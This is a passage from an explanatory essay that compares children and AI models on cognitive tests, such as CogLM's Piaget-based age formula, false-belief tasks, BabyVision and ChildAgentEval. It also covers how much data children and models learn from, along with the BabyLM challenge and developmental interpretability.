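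The university published almost the same text under a second headline, *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*. The first headline fits the vocabulary results, and the second fits the results on the "why" questions. The researchers share the blame for the first one, since they had called an earlier report "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". Taken literally, that title means little, because the average IQ is 100 at every age.

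Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create an AI* objected to the press release at the time. It argued that a four-year-old is brilliant because she learns from living in the world, which ConceptNet could not do, and that real intelligence also requires self-awareness. The first argument is good, but the subtest scores are enough to reject the headline without the second.

Ohlsson and colleagues wanted to find out which questions were hard for AI, and the test worked well for that. ConceptNet was weak at explaining everyday behaviour, earning only two points in total on those questions. Current chatbots answer them easily.

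### CogLM and Piaget's stages

The second case is newer and has a formula. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *CogLM*, started from the work of Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who thought that children's thinking develops in four stages. Their benchmark has 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities, which they assigned to the stages like this:

| Stage | Piaget's ages | Example from the benchmark |
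|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensorimotor | 0–2 | Is a ball still on the table after a cloth covers it? |
| 2. Preoperational | 2–7 | Which object best represents love? (A rose) |
| 3. Concrete operational | 7–12 | Does a stone's total mass change if you cut it in two? |
| 4. Formal operational | Over 12 | Put fishing, yoga and a hike in an order that obeys certain rules |

Psychologists no longer accept all of this. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) reports that researchers could not agree on the ages at which children acquire each ability, and that even many of Piaget's successors have largely given up the idea of distinct stages. The broader idea that children build complex abilities on simpler ones remains more widely accepted.

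CogLM collected its own age norms instead of relying on Piaget's ages. It gave 100 of its questions to people aged 6 to 20, received 207 completed questionnaires, and kept the 141 that had taken at least ten minutes. Older participants scored higher, with a correlation of 0.74 between age and score. CogLM treats this as evidence that the benchmark agrees with Piaget's theory, but scores on most school exams would also rise with age.

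Next, they corrected the scores for guessing. On a yes-or-no question, a person who knows nothing will be right half the time, so 50% correct counts as 0 and 100% correct counts as 100. Anyone who does worse than chance gets a negative score. The corrected scores for the four stages, $A_1$ to $A_4$, then go into a formula:

$$\text{age} = b + w_1A_1 + w_2A_2 + w_3A_3 + w_4A_4$$

The researchers chose the constant $b$ and the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ by regression, which means finding the values that bring the calculated ages as close as possible to the participants' real ages. They used four-fifths of the questionnaires for this. The resulting weights were in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 1.4 : 2.5. These are some of the results, with the scores for each stage averaged and rounded:

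| Test-taker | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Calculated age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 30 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 88 | 64 | 28 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 93 | 83 | 73 | 20.0 |
| Human adults | 99 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 21.5 |

Under these weights, a gain at one stage can offset a loss at another. If a model loses 26 points at stage 1, its age drops by 26 × 1 = 26 units, but a gain of only 10 points at stage 2 restores them, because 10 × 2.6 = 26. A model could become much worse at knowing that hidden objects still exist, become slightly better at knowing what a rose stands for, and stay the same age. This fits poorly with Piaget's theory, in which later abilities depend on earlier ones.

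The low weight for stage 1 probably comes from the choice of participants, who were between 6 and 20. Nearly everyone over 6 knows that a covered ball is still there, so the question doesn't help tell a seven-year-old from a seventeen-year-old. The regression measures how well an ability separates people in that age range, so it can't measure how much a mind needs that ability.

We can recover the rest of the formula from the published scores and ages. It is approximately:

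$$\text{age} = 3.7 + 0.0256 \times (A_1 + 2.6A_2 + 1.4A_3 + 2.5A_4)$$

Someone who guessed every answer would score about zero at each stage and have a calculated age of 3.7. A perfect score gives the maximum age, 22.9. A machine that guessed at stage 1 but answered everything else perfectly would have a calculated age of 20.3, slightly higher than GPT-4's.

The result for OPT-6.7B, a small language model from 2022, is almost this absurd. It scored −4 for knowing that things stay where they are, meaning it got 24 of the 50 yes-or-no questions right, one fewer than expected from tossing a coin. Babies learn this in their first two years, according to Piaget, yet the model's calculated age was six and a half. Random guessing would give 3.7 of those years. Most of the rest came from questions such as what colour snow is, which the model could answer from its training text.

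The age also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. Older models can't follow instructions well, so the team attached each possible answer to the question and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability. They also asked GPT-2 to choose a letter, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test, and its scores fell. Putting the scores into the formula gives GPT-2 an age of about 5 with the first method and about 2 with the second.

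Wang and colleagues tested the formula on the remaining fifth of the questionnaires, covering about 28 people, and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between calculated and real ages. This means the formula put people in nearly the right order, but the correlation would be the same if every calculated age were five years too high. More importantly, the test included only humans, so it can't show that the formula works for machines.

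CogLM's age is also a version of Thurstone's second definition, because the regression estimates the average age of people with a given set of scores. The age therefore depends on whom the researchers tested. If they had included as many forty-year-olds as twenty-year-olds, and both had done equally well, the formula would have given GPT-4 an age closer to 30. The researchers said that GPT-4 matched a twenty-year-old "under our testing framework". That qualification matters because the sample behind the formula included nobody over 20.

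### Whether the test measures the same thing

Behind both cases is a requirement that psychologists call measurement invariance. A score keeps its meaning from one group to another only if the test measures the same thing in both. More exactly, people with the same ability should get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to:

$$E(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group 1}) = E(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{group 2})$$

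Suppose a London school gives an arithmetic test full of long word problems to local children and to children who have just arrived from Brazil. The test mostly measures arithmetic among the local children, but it also measures English among the new arrivals. A Brazilian girl who calculates as well as a local classmate will get a lower score, and a teacher who converts that score into a mental age will conclude that she is behind in arithmetic.

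Psychologists can't observe ability directly, so they look for signs that a test works differently in the two groups. They check whether answers to the same questions are correlated in both groups, and whether each question is equally hard for people from either group with the same total score. The word problems would fail the second check, because the new arrivals would do worse on them, and better on plain sums, than local children with the same total score.

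Ohlsson and colleagues expected ConceptNet to do worse on Similarities than on Vocabulary, because Similarities requires a child to understand two words and then work out what they share. It did at least as well on Similarities, and they suggest this is because its software was designed to find what concepts have in common. A high score on that subtest, which is a sign of reasoning in a child, may in ConceptNet reflect what its designers had been working on. An earlier version of the system scored 19 on Similarities, far above the later version's 13, although the update was minor and the number of concepts grew by only about 5%.

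The evidence from CogLM is more mixed. Wang and colleagues point out that the models' scores fall from each stage to the next, which they consider consistent with humans. If the models had scored highest on the last stage, we would have more reason to doubt the comparison. But within a stage, a model's scores can vary much more than adults' scores do. In the fourth stage, GPT-4 scored 99 on deducing facts from a set of rules and 59 on planning, while the adults scored 100 and 96. GPT-3.5 scored only 7 on planning, barely better than guessing, and still got a calculated age of 16. Even if the same questions were hard for machines and people, the reasons might differ.

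When a test isn't invariant, the age score can be too low as well as too high. GPT-2 scored three years younger when it had to choose a letter, which may have been a problem with the format of the questions. The raw results are still useful. For example, GPT-4 was much better at deduction than at planning, and a developer could act on that without knowing what age it corresponds to.

A score can also lose its meaning if the test-taker already knows the questions or answers, which worried the early testers. Stern thought the basic weakness of every scale with fixed questions was that nobody could rule out coaching. Binet and Simon advised examiners to wait six months before testing a child again and to make sure that classmates didn't pass on the answers. CogLM's questions are on the internet, and a newer model trained on them would probably get a higher age.

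## Children and AI models on the same tests

CogLM and the preschool IQ test turned scores into ages with a formula or a table of norms. Other researchers gave children and AI models the same or similar tasks and compared the results directly. These comparisons still depend on whether a task measures the same thing in a child and in a machine, which is the central question in several of the experiments.

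### What other people believe

The best-known comparison uses false-belief tasks. Psychologists use these to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In one standard task, someone finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child has to say what that person expects to find before opening it. Young children tend to say popcorn, because they know it's there, while older children say chocolate. In another version, which Rodney Brooks gives as an example for an eight-year-old, a toy is moved to a different box while someone isn't looking.

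The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave tasks of both kinds to 11 language models. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). To make sure that the models hadn't seen the tasks in training, he had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write 40 new ones, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But the children's results came from earlier studies, so the comparison depends on the new tasks being about as hard as the old ones.

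Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, made small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but failed the changed one, answering as if the person couldn't see inside. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually go, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 was doing. A newer model's success with the transparent bag would be weaker evidence than it once was, because Ullman's examples have been online since 2023.

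Other researchers gave GPT-4 theory-of-mind tests from earlier studies. It did as well as people on false beliefs and better than people on irony and other non-literal remarks, whereas on Kosinski's new tasks it matched six-year-olds. *Understanding Large Language Models* warns that the old tests were probably in GPT-4's training data, which may explain some of the difference.

### Letter puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet

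Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four AI models on letter puzzles. For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", most people answer that "g h" changes to "g i", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Everyone tried five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then five with the same or very similar rules in Greek letters, and five more in a made-up alphabet of keyboard symbols. They could see the order of each alphabet. The researchers ran each model about 55 times on slightly different versions.

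| Test-taker | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

A press release from the University of Amsterdam said that children "easily defeated AI", by 67% to 34%. Those figures cover only the puzzles that used symbols, and the AI figure is an average of four models. On the ordinary alphabet, the models averaged 73% and the children 62%. Over all fifteen puzzles, the children got 66% right and GPT-4o got 65%. Changing the alphabet made no real difference to people, but GPT-4o fell from nearly adult performance to well below that of an eight-year-old.

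GPT-4o's score also depended on how the answers were marked. Someone could answer "g c" to the example by assuming that the rule is to replace the last letter with "c". Stevenson and colleagues accept that this answer is defensible, but they marked it wrong because people prefer the other one. No child or adult in the study used this rule, whereas GPT-4o used it in 13% of its answers. If those answers counted as correct, its overall score would rise to 78%, comfortably above the children's.

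The researchers tested each rule separately to find out why the symbols were so hard. The models could easily repeat a symbol, which doesn't require knowing its place in the alphabet. They had much more trouble finding the symbol before a given symbol, or the one two places after it. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't grasped the general idea of an alphabet as an ordered list, an idea that even young children apply to anything in a row.

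That may be right, but the models also had to answer in at most ten tokens (short pieces of text), so they couldn't write out their steps, while a child could stop and count along the row. In a separate study, GPT-4 solved puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets by writing and running a program that numbered the symbols. This is very different from what children do, as Stevenson and colleagues point out, but a careful adult might do something similar with a pencil.

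All four models are from 2024 or earlier. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% and 95.8% on the two sets of ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which also require applying a rule to new material. A current model with time to reason would probably do far better on the symbols than GPT-4o did.

### Visual puzzles

The Amsterdam group chose letters partly because models were still bad at pictures. *KiVA* (2024) tested visual analogies with household objects and toys that children know. An object changes in colour, size, orientation or number, and the test-taker has to apply the same change to another object. If a toy car doubles in size, the right answer for a cup is the picture in which it has also doubled. GPT-4V, o1 and two smaller models all did worse than people. The researchers avoided the abstract shapes used in most such tests because children first learn to reason by analogy with ordinary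 things, which are also what vision models have mostly seen in training.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with children of particular ages. Its 388 questions need little language and drew on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. In one, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins, and the test-taker has to say which item goes in which bin. Others involve mazes, shadows, folded paper and counting blocks in a pile.

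Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On the tangled lines, Gemini switched to the wrong line at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. No model got more than about a fifth of the block-counting questions right, while the adults got all of them right.

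The children did only 20 of the questions, in a 45-minute lesson. They all came from one school, with 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12). Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini was the only one consistently above that level, and it was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds, which is four questions on a 20-question test. A model that could answer half of all such questions would quite often get eight or twelve right, depending on which ones the researchers picked. The test is therefore good evidence that the models were far behind adults and older children, but weak evidence for placing any of them between ages 3 and 6.

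These results are also out of date. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores about 55% on BabyVision when tested in the ordinary way and 81% with better handling of the images. In under a year, the gap between adults and the best reported model shrank from 44 points to 13.

### Early and late abilities

In the January results, GPT-5.2 did no better than three-year-olds on BabyVision's short test, though it had beaten professionals in half of its comparisons on GDPval. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, looked for this pattern systematically. They wrote 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities that they arranged by Piaget's stages, and gave them to 230 models. For example, a video shows a ball disappearing under one of several cups,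 which then change places, and the model has to say where the ball is. Here are the results for six of the abilities:

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | Earliest | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Earliest | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Working out what someone else can see | Middle | 92% | 43% | 55% |
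| Expecting objects to obey everyday physics | Middle | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Understanding what others want | Last | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | Last | 92% | 97% | 98% |

The models matched or beat people on some of the supposedly late abilities and fell far behind on several early ones. Larger models were better at the late abilities, but size helped much less with most of the early ones, and larger models were worse at working out what someone else can see. Skill at the early abilities was also a poor predictor of skill at the later ones, which would be strange in a child who builds the later abilities on the earlier ones.

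No single age can describe a profile like this, because o1 would be an adult judged by tool use but younger than a toddler judged by hidden objects. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that some adult tasks are easy for computers, while some of a baby's abilities are very hard. For language models, this may be partly because they learn from text, and people have written many calculus textbooks but rarely write that a ball under a cup is still there.

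No children took this test, and the "people" in the table are adults recruited online. The order of the abilities comes from a theory of development that psychologists no longer fully accept. Understanding what others want is in the last stage, which Piaget placed after the age of 12, but a toddler can tell that her brother wants the biscuit. Tool use is also placed late, but most toddlers can use a spoon. Moving those two abilities to an earlier stage would remove much of the models' advantage on late abilities.

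CogLM used the same four stages and found the opposite, with models doing best on the earliest stage and worst on the last. This is most likely because its questions were in words. A model can learn from text that covered objects still exist and yet lose track of a ball in a video. So the claim that models fail at what children learn early is mostly true of seeing and of keeping track of things in space, and much less true of early knowledge that can be put into words.

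### Why a pass can mislead

A person who passes a test has usually used the ability it measures, but a model may have seen the test before or may rely on a clue that happens to point to the right answer. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues made a second version of 45 of their questions, keeping the wording but changing the picture so that the right answer was reversed. One pair shows a bridge that seems to narrow into the distance. In an ordinary photograph, the narrowing is only an effect of perspective, so a model could learn that such things don't really narrow and answer without looking closely at the picture. That answer would be wrong in the second version.

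Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the changed versions, so they were probably relying on what is usually true. Others did badly on the originals and well on the changed versions. Their success on the changed versions doesn't show that they understood the idea, because a model that always judges the bridge by its appearance will be right whenever the appearance is accurate. Someone who understood the idea would do equally well on both versions. Most models did better than chance on both, but almost none did equally well.

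### Why a failure can mislead

Psychologists have long distinguished what someone can do from what they show on a particular test, and babies are the classic example. When Piaget covered a toy, young babies didn't search for it, and he concluded that they don't know hidden things still exist. But his test partly measured whether babies could plan and reach. Later experimenters measured where babies looked instead, and found signs that they know hidden things still exist at three or four months.

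AI models have an equivalent problem with vision. In the model that Zhan and colleagues examined most closely, a component called the encoder converts each square of 32 by 32 pixels into a single token, and fine detail inside a square tends to blur. In one of their photographs, a shoe with four white stripes is only 63 pixels wide, so it covers two tokens, and the model counts three stripes. When the researchers enlarge the whole photograph four times, which adds no new information, the shoe covers eight tokens and the model counts four stripes.

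Choosing a better size for each image raised Kimi K3's BabyVision score from about 55% to 74%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 34% to 57%. Letting Kimi K3 zoom in on details while keeping the full picture in view raised its score to 81%. The researchers didn't retrain either model. Much of what had looked like missing "visual primitives" was closer to poor eyesight, and we wouldn't conclude that a seven-year-old has the mind of a toddler because she is too short-sighted to follow a line on the blackboard.

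Poor vision is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues put between 6 and 20 small shapes in a row that covered ten tokens. When there were more shapes than tokens, the model never counted them correctly. But a simple statistical program could read the right number from the same ten tokens every time, so the information had got through the encoder and the language model couldn't use it. Reasoning also matters. With the improved images, Kimi K3 scored 81% at its highest reasoning effort but only 58% at its lowest.

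An unfamiliar format can also hide an ability. Li and colleagues found that most changes to their instructions, including the promise of a $200 tip, made no difference, but a short description of the idea being tested raised accuracy by more than six points. Some models evidently had relevant knowledge that the plain question didn't bring out. Other changes of format don't help. Children often solve mazes by drawing, so the BabyVision team let image generators draw their answers to 280 adapted questions. The best one got 18% right, and none solved any of the mazes.

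A failure caused by bad input is still evidence about how well a model works in ordinary use, though it is poor evidence about what the model could do with better input. If a model miscounts the pills in a photograph, the error can harm a patient who relies on the count, even if the model would have counted correctly in a larger photograph.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The researchers who run these experiments have adopted a set of precautions, most of which are familiar from work with children and animals.

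The first is to have new questions written, preferably by someone who doesn't know which result the experimenter expects, as Kosinski did. The second is to check that the test-taker understands the task. Before using puzzles in made-up alphabets, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT models to name the next or previous letter. They were generally right, so their failures on the full puzzles weren't due to misunderstanding the words. A third is to use changed versions of a test, like Ullman's transparent bag and Li's bridge, since a test-taker who has only learned the usual answer will get them wrong.

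Conditions should also be as similar as possible. Stevenson and colleagues kept each model's earlier questions and answers in view so that it could learn as it went along, as the children could. But the models got a worked example that the children did not, and the researchers tried five ways of wording the puzzles for the models and reported the most successful. Both choices favoured the models, while the ten-token limit put them at a disadvantage. It's hard to say which had the larger effect, but the paper describes all three differences, so another team can test them one at a time.

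Researchers need to choose and test the children as carefully as the models. Ideally, many children from more than one school answer the same questions as the models. The letter study tested pupils from a single Montessori school on a tablet, although they didn't normally work on tablets. BabyVision also used children from one school, and warns that children elsewhere might do differently.

The last precaution is to look at the wrong answers, because two test-takers with the same score may need quite different help. Children's mistakes on the letter puzzles were further from the expected answer than the models' were. For example, when the answer was "l l n n", three children wrote "m m", while GPT-4o sometimes wrote "l m m n".

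### Asking a model to act like a seven-year-old

These experiments all test whether a model can do what a child can do. But there are also things a seven-year-old can't yet do, such as remember a long string of digits in reverse. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce both a child's abilities and a child's limits. They had in mind tutors and other products for children, which may need to predict what a child will find confusing.

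Shen and colleagues' benchmark, ChildAgentEval, has ten tests modelled on the Wechsler scale, a standard intelligence test for children. Agents take the tests in a web browser, clicking and typing their answers. The researchers told agents built on six models to perform like a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16. An agent succeeds if it scores lower when told to perform like a younger child.

For most of the models, simply naming an age had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 earned 53% of the available points as a seven-year-old and 52% as a sixteen-year-old. The researchers then compared its results with the norms for each age. On the usual IQ scale, they come out like this:

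| Part of the test | GPT-5.4 as a 7-year-old | GPT-5.4 as a 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | 70 | 52 |
| Speed | 79 | 68 |
| Overall | 131 | 103 |

When GPT-5.4 played an average sixteen-year-old, it scored extremely high on memory and very low on visual puzzles, even though its result in the bottom row is almost exactly average for that age. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers wrote their own questions but used the standard test's norm tables, which may not suit those questions.

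Next, Shen and colleagues used recordings and writing by people aged 6 to 17 to set detailed limits for each age group, covering vocabulary, the number of reasoning steps, how much the agent could remember from one page to the next, and typical mistakes. With these limits, the scores of the four proprietary models rose with the target age, or at least didn't fall. GPT-5.4 went from 41% for the youngest group to 50% for the oldest. The scores of the two open-weight models changed little.

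Language was the easiest to adjust. Memory was much harder, and GPT-5.4 still repeated every string of digits perfectly at every target age. Gemini 3.1 Pro adjusted better, with scores rising from 47% in the youngest group to 100% in the oldest, though the software may have produced this rise partly by withholding information from the model. Visual reasoning was also hard to adjust, because the models were too weak at it to improve as the target age rose. None of the six scored more than 15% on a test of arranging blocks, with or without the limits, though such uniformly low scores may also reflect the difficulty of arranging blocks through a web page.

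This experiment shows, as the others couldn't, that making a model perform like a younger child requires adjusting its abilities one at a time. Some of them hardly move, and others are too low to begin with. If a model were like a child who is simply further along, turning everything down together would work. The experiment also gives reason to be wary of apps that promise to talk to a child "at her level", since an agent may use a seven-year-old's words and still give her six instructions to remember at once.

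### Using the tests without an age

If developers learn that a model loses track of lines where they cross, or miscounts shapes that share a token, they can change how it receives images, as Zhan and colleagues did.

Tests made for children are good at finding such weaknesses because they separate abilities that adult tasks combine. An engineering exam may require reading a diagram, remembering a formula and doing a calculation, so a model with an excellent memory can score well even if it has trouble with the diagram. Memory can't compensate in the same way on a maze, which requires no memorized knowledge. Li and colleagues also found that models that did well on most of the basic abilities they tested tended to do well on 26 other public benchmarks. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may simply be better at both, but it suggests that the simple tests measure more than skill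 at children's puzzles.

They can also help someone decide where to use a model. BabyVision's tangled-line questions, one of its 22 types, matter a great deal to a company that wants AI to check wiring diagrams but matter little to a company that wants help with contracts.

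## Comparing how children and AI models learn

People who speak of AI "growing up" imply that training a model is like a childhood. That claim is separate from any comparison of test scores, because a model could match a seven-year-old on every test and still have learned in a completely different way.

### Training and childhood

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then learns from feedback. Yann LeCun describes the usual feedback method in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the answers are programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can check them instead. Once people start using the model, its internal numbers normally stay fixed,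 though it can still work things out within a conversation or from saved notes.

A child learns from many kinds of experience at once, rather than in separate stages like these. At breakfast, a toddler hears "careful, it's hot", sees the steam, touches the bowl and notices her father's expression. The next day, she still remembers what she learned.

Children and AI models also learn in nearly opposite orders. A model starts with text, including court judgments and physics papers, and gets reactions to its own behaviour only near the end of training. A child gets reactions from her first day and usually can't read until she is five or six. Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what "red" means in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They struggle to answer, although small children learn the word easily from seeing red things. A model trained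 only on text can learn that red is a colour and that fire engines are red, but it has never seen anything red. Many current models also train on pictures, which narrows this difference, but they still can't pick up a tomato and ask what it is.

### The gap in words

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child who hears very little language might hear a tenth of that, or 6 million. He gives GPT-3's training data as 500 billion tokens, and a leaked company figure for a later model was 3.6 trillion. If we treat a token as a word, the models received between 8,000 and 600,000 times as much language as a five-year-old has heard. In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*,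 he put the difference at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000, and sometimes as much as a million.

Yet even the child who has heard 6 million words can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Frank offers three explanations, which could all be true. Evolution may have prepared children's brains to learn quickly about objects and people. Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Much of what they hear comes from people who are talking to them and responding to what they do. He adds that some of the gap may come from testing, since researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help and models hard ones. But different tests couldn't remove the gap entirely, because adults pass most of the models' tests too, and even an avid reader of 20 has encountered only about 400 million words.

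### The gap in bytes

LeCun does the arithmetic in bytes and gets the opposite result. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he says a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and estimates that her optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, which comes to roughly 1,000 trillion bytes. A large model at the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes. By this estimate, the child has received 50 times as much data as the model.

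He has since changed his estimates. In a 2026 talk, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he gave about 100 trillion bytes for all the text on the internet and, despite the headline, about the same for the child. The text figure is five times as large as before, and the child's is a tenth as large. Over the same 16,000 hours, the child's new figure implies that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second.

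Here are the three counts for a four-year-old, with Frank's upper estimate for the words she hears:

| Unit | Child | Model's text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 48 million | 7.5 trillion | The model has about 150,000 times as many |
| Bytes, 2024 estimate | 1,000 trillion | 20 trillion | The child has 50 times as many |
| Bytes, 2026 estimate | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | Equal |

The first two rows describe the same child and the same 10 trillion tokens. Counting words leaves out nearly everything that happens to a child, such as watching a cup fall. It also counts the words in the hundredth "put your shoes on" the same as those in a new sentence from an encyclopedia.

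Counting bytes has the opposite fault. At LeCun's 2024 rate, all the speech a child hears in four years, written out as text, takes up as many bytes as six seconds of looking, yet she learns more from the speech. Lex Fridman made a similar objection on the podcast, that language is already very compressed. LeCun's answer, according to notes on his argument in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), is that the repetition in video is useful because a system that learns by prediction needs material in which one moment helps to predict the next.

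That is a good reason to think video is worth learning from, but it doesn't show that a byte of video is as useful as a byte of text. Children born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's estimate, yet still learn to talk, reason and find their way around the house.

Words are the better unit for measuring how efficiently a child or a model learns language. Bytes are more relevant to LeCun's question of whether text contains enough information to teach a machine how the physical world behaves. We can't use either unit to determine whether a child or a model has had more experience overall, because there is no way to convert spoken sentences into seconds of sight.

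### Models trained on child-sized text

Researchers can remove the difference in word count by training a model on only as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced in *Call for Papers*, is based on this idea. Under the current rules, published in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), entrants may use up to 100 million words of text in the Strict track and up to 10 million in the Strict-Small track. In both tracks, they may train a model on its full allowance about ten times. The organisers supply a collection that includes conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and articles from Simple English Wikipedia, but entrants can replace it with their own.

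These limits only roughly match a child's experience. A hundred million words is more than Frank's upper estimate for a five-year-old, and no child hears every conversation ten times. The organisers introduced the limit on repetition in 2025, partly because they considered hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed, GPT-BERT from 2024, got 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults get about 90%. GPT-BERT set those scores before the limit on repetition was introduced. A third of its training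 text also came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so it benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit in 2025, no entry in the Strict track beat it.

Models score about as high in other languages as in English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best scores on similar tests as of May 2026 as 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese. Its own French model scored 86%. Each language has a different test, so the percentages don't show which language is easiest to learn.

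Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare ten leading Strict-Small entries from September 2026 on a wider range of tests. Their results on three of them show how uneven the learning is:

| Task | Scores of the ten entries | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the grammatical sentence | 67–73% | 50% |
| Say where an object is after several moves | 17–29% | About 20%, if there are five choices as in 2025 |
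| Judge how to use everyday objects | 36–41% | 37.5% |

These models learn a fair amount of grammar from ten million words but almost nothing about using everyday objects. This fits LeCun's view that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, although much larger models have learned a good deal about it from much more text.

### Whether children need built-in grammar

Linguists care about these results because of an old argument by Noam Chomsky. He pointed out that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Language models have no such constraints built in, so a model that learned grammar from about as many words as a child hears would be strong evidence against his conclusion.

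The models do worst on the constructions that matter most to his argument. To turn "The girl who is singing is tall" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", which gives "Is the girl who is singing tall?" Someone who always moves the first one will say "Is the girl who singing is tall?", a mistake children rarely make. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on up to 50 million words did barely better than guessing on questions, and that more text didn't help.

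They conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted nor vindicated Chomsky. This seems right, because a single clear success would prove that a learner can manage without built-in grammar, while any number of failures might only mean that researchers haven't found the right training method. The competition has still shown that a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most ordinary grammar. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some of the 2025 models were comparable on BLiMP to a model with 70 billion parameters.

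### Testing what makes children efficient

BabyLM has also provided a rough test of two of Frank's explanations. If sight makes children efficient learners, pictures should help a small model, and if social interaction does, a teacher should too. So far neither has helped much. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on pictures and text beat the organisers' own models, and no entry that learned from a teacher beat the best text-only entries. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reached a similarly negative conclusion about both dialogue and reinforcement learning inspired by child development.

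These are weak tests of how children learn in a family. The pictures were photographs with captions, the teacher was another language model, and only one team entered the picture track in 2025. A parent who says "cup" when a child reaches for one is naming something the child already wants, at the moment she wants it.

The way adults talk to small children, with short sentences and few rare words, doesn't reliably help models either. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared training on such speech with training on Wikipedia in English, French and German. Bazin and colleagues take findings like this as a sign that models and children learn differently, but they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how much this kind of speech matters to children. Among the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia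 who farm and forage, adults rarely speak directly to small children, who learn the language anyway. If children don't need such speech, its failure to reliably help models isn't evidence that the two learn differently.

### The order in which models learn

Another way to test the analogy is to look inside a model during training and see what it learns first. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research on this. One of the best-studied mechanisms is the induction head, which helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Agnieszka Nowak" once. When "Agnieszka" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier mention and predicts the word that followed it, "Nowak". Induction heads depend on a simpler mechanism that forms first and keeps track of which word came before which.

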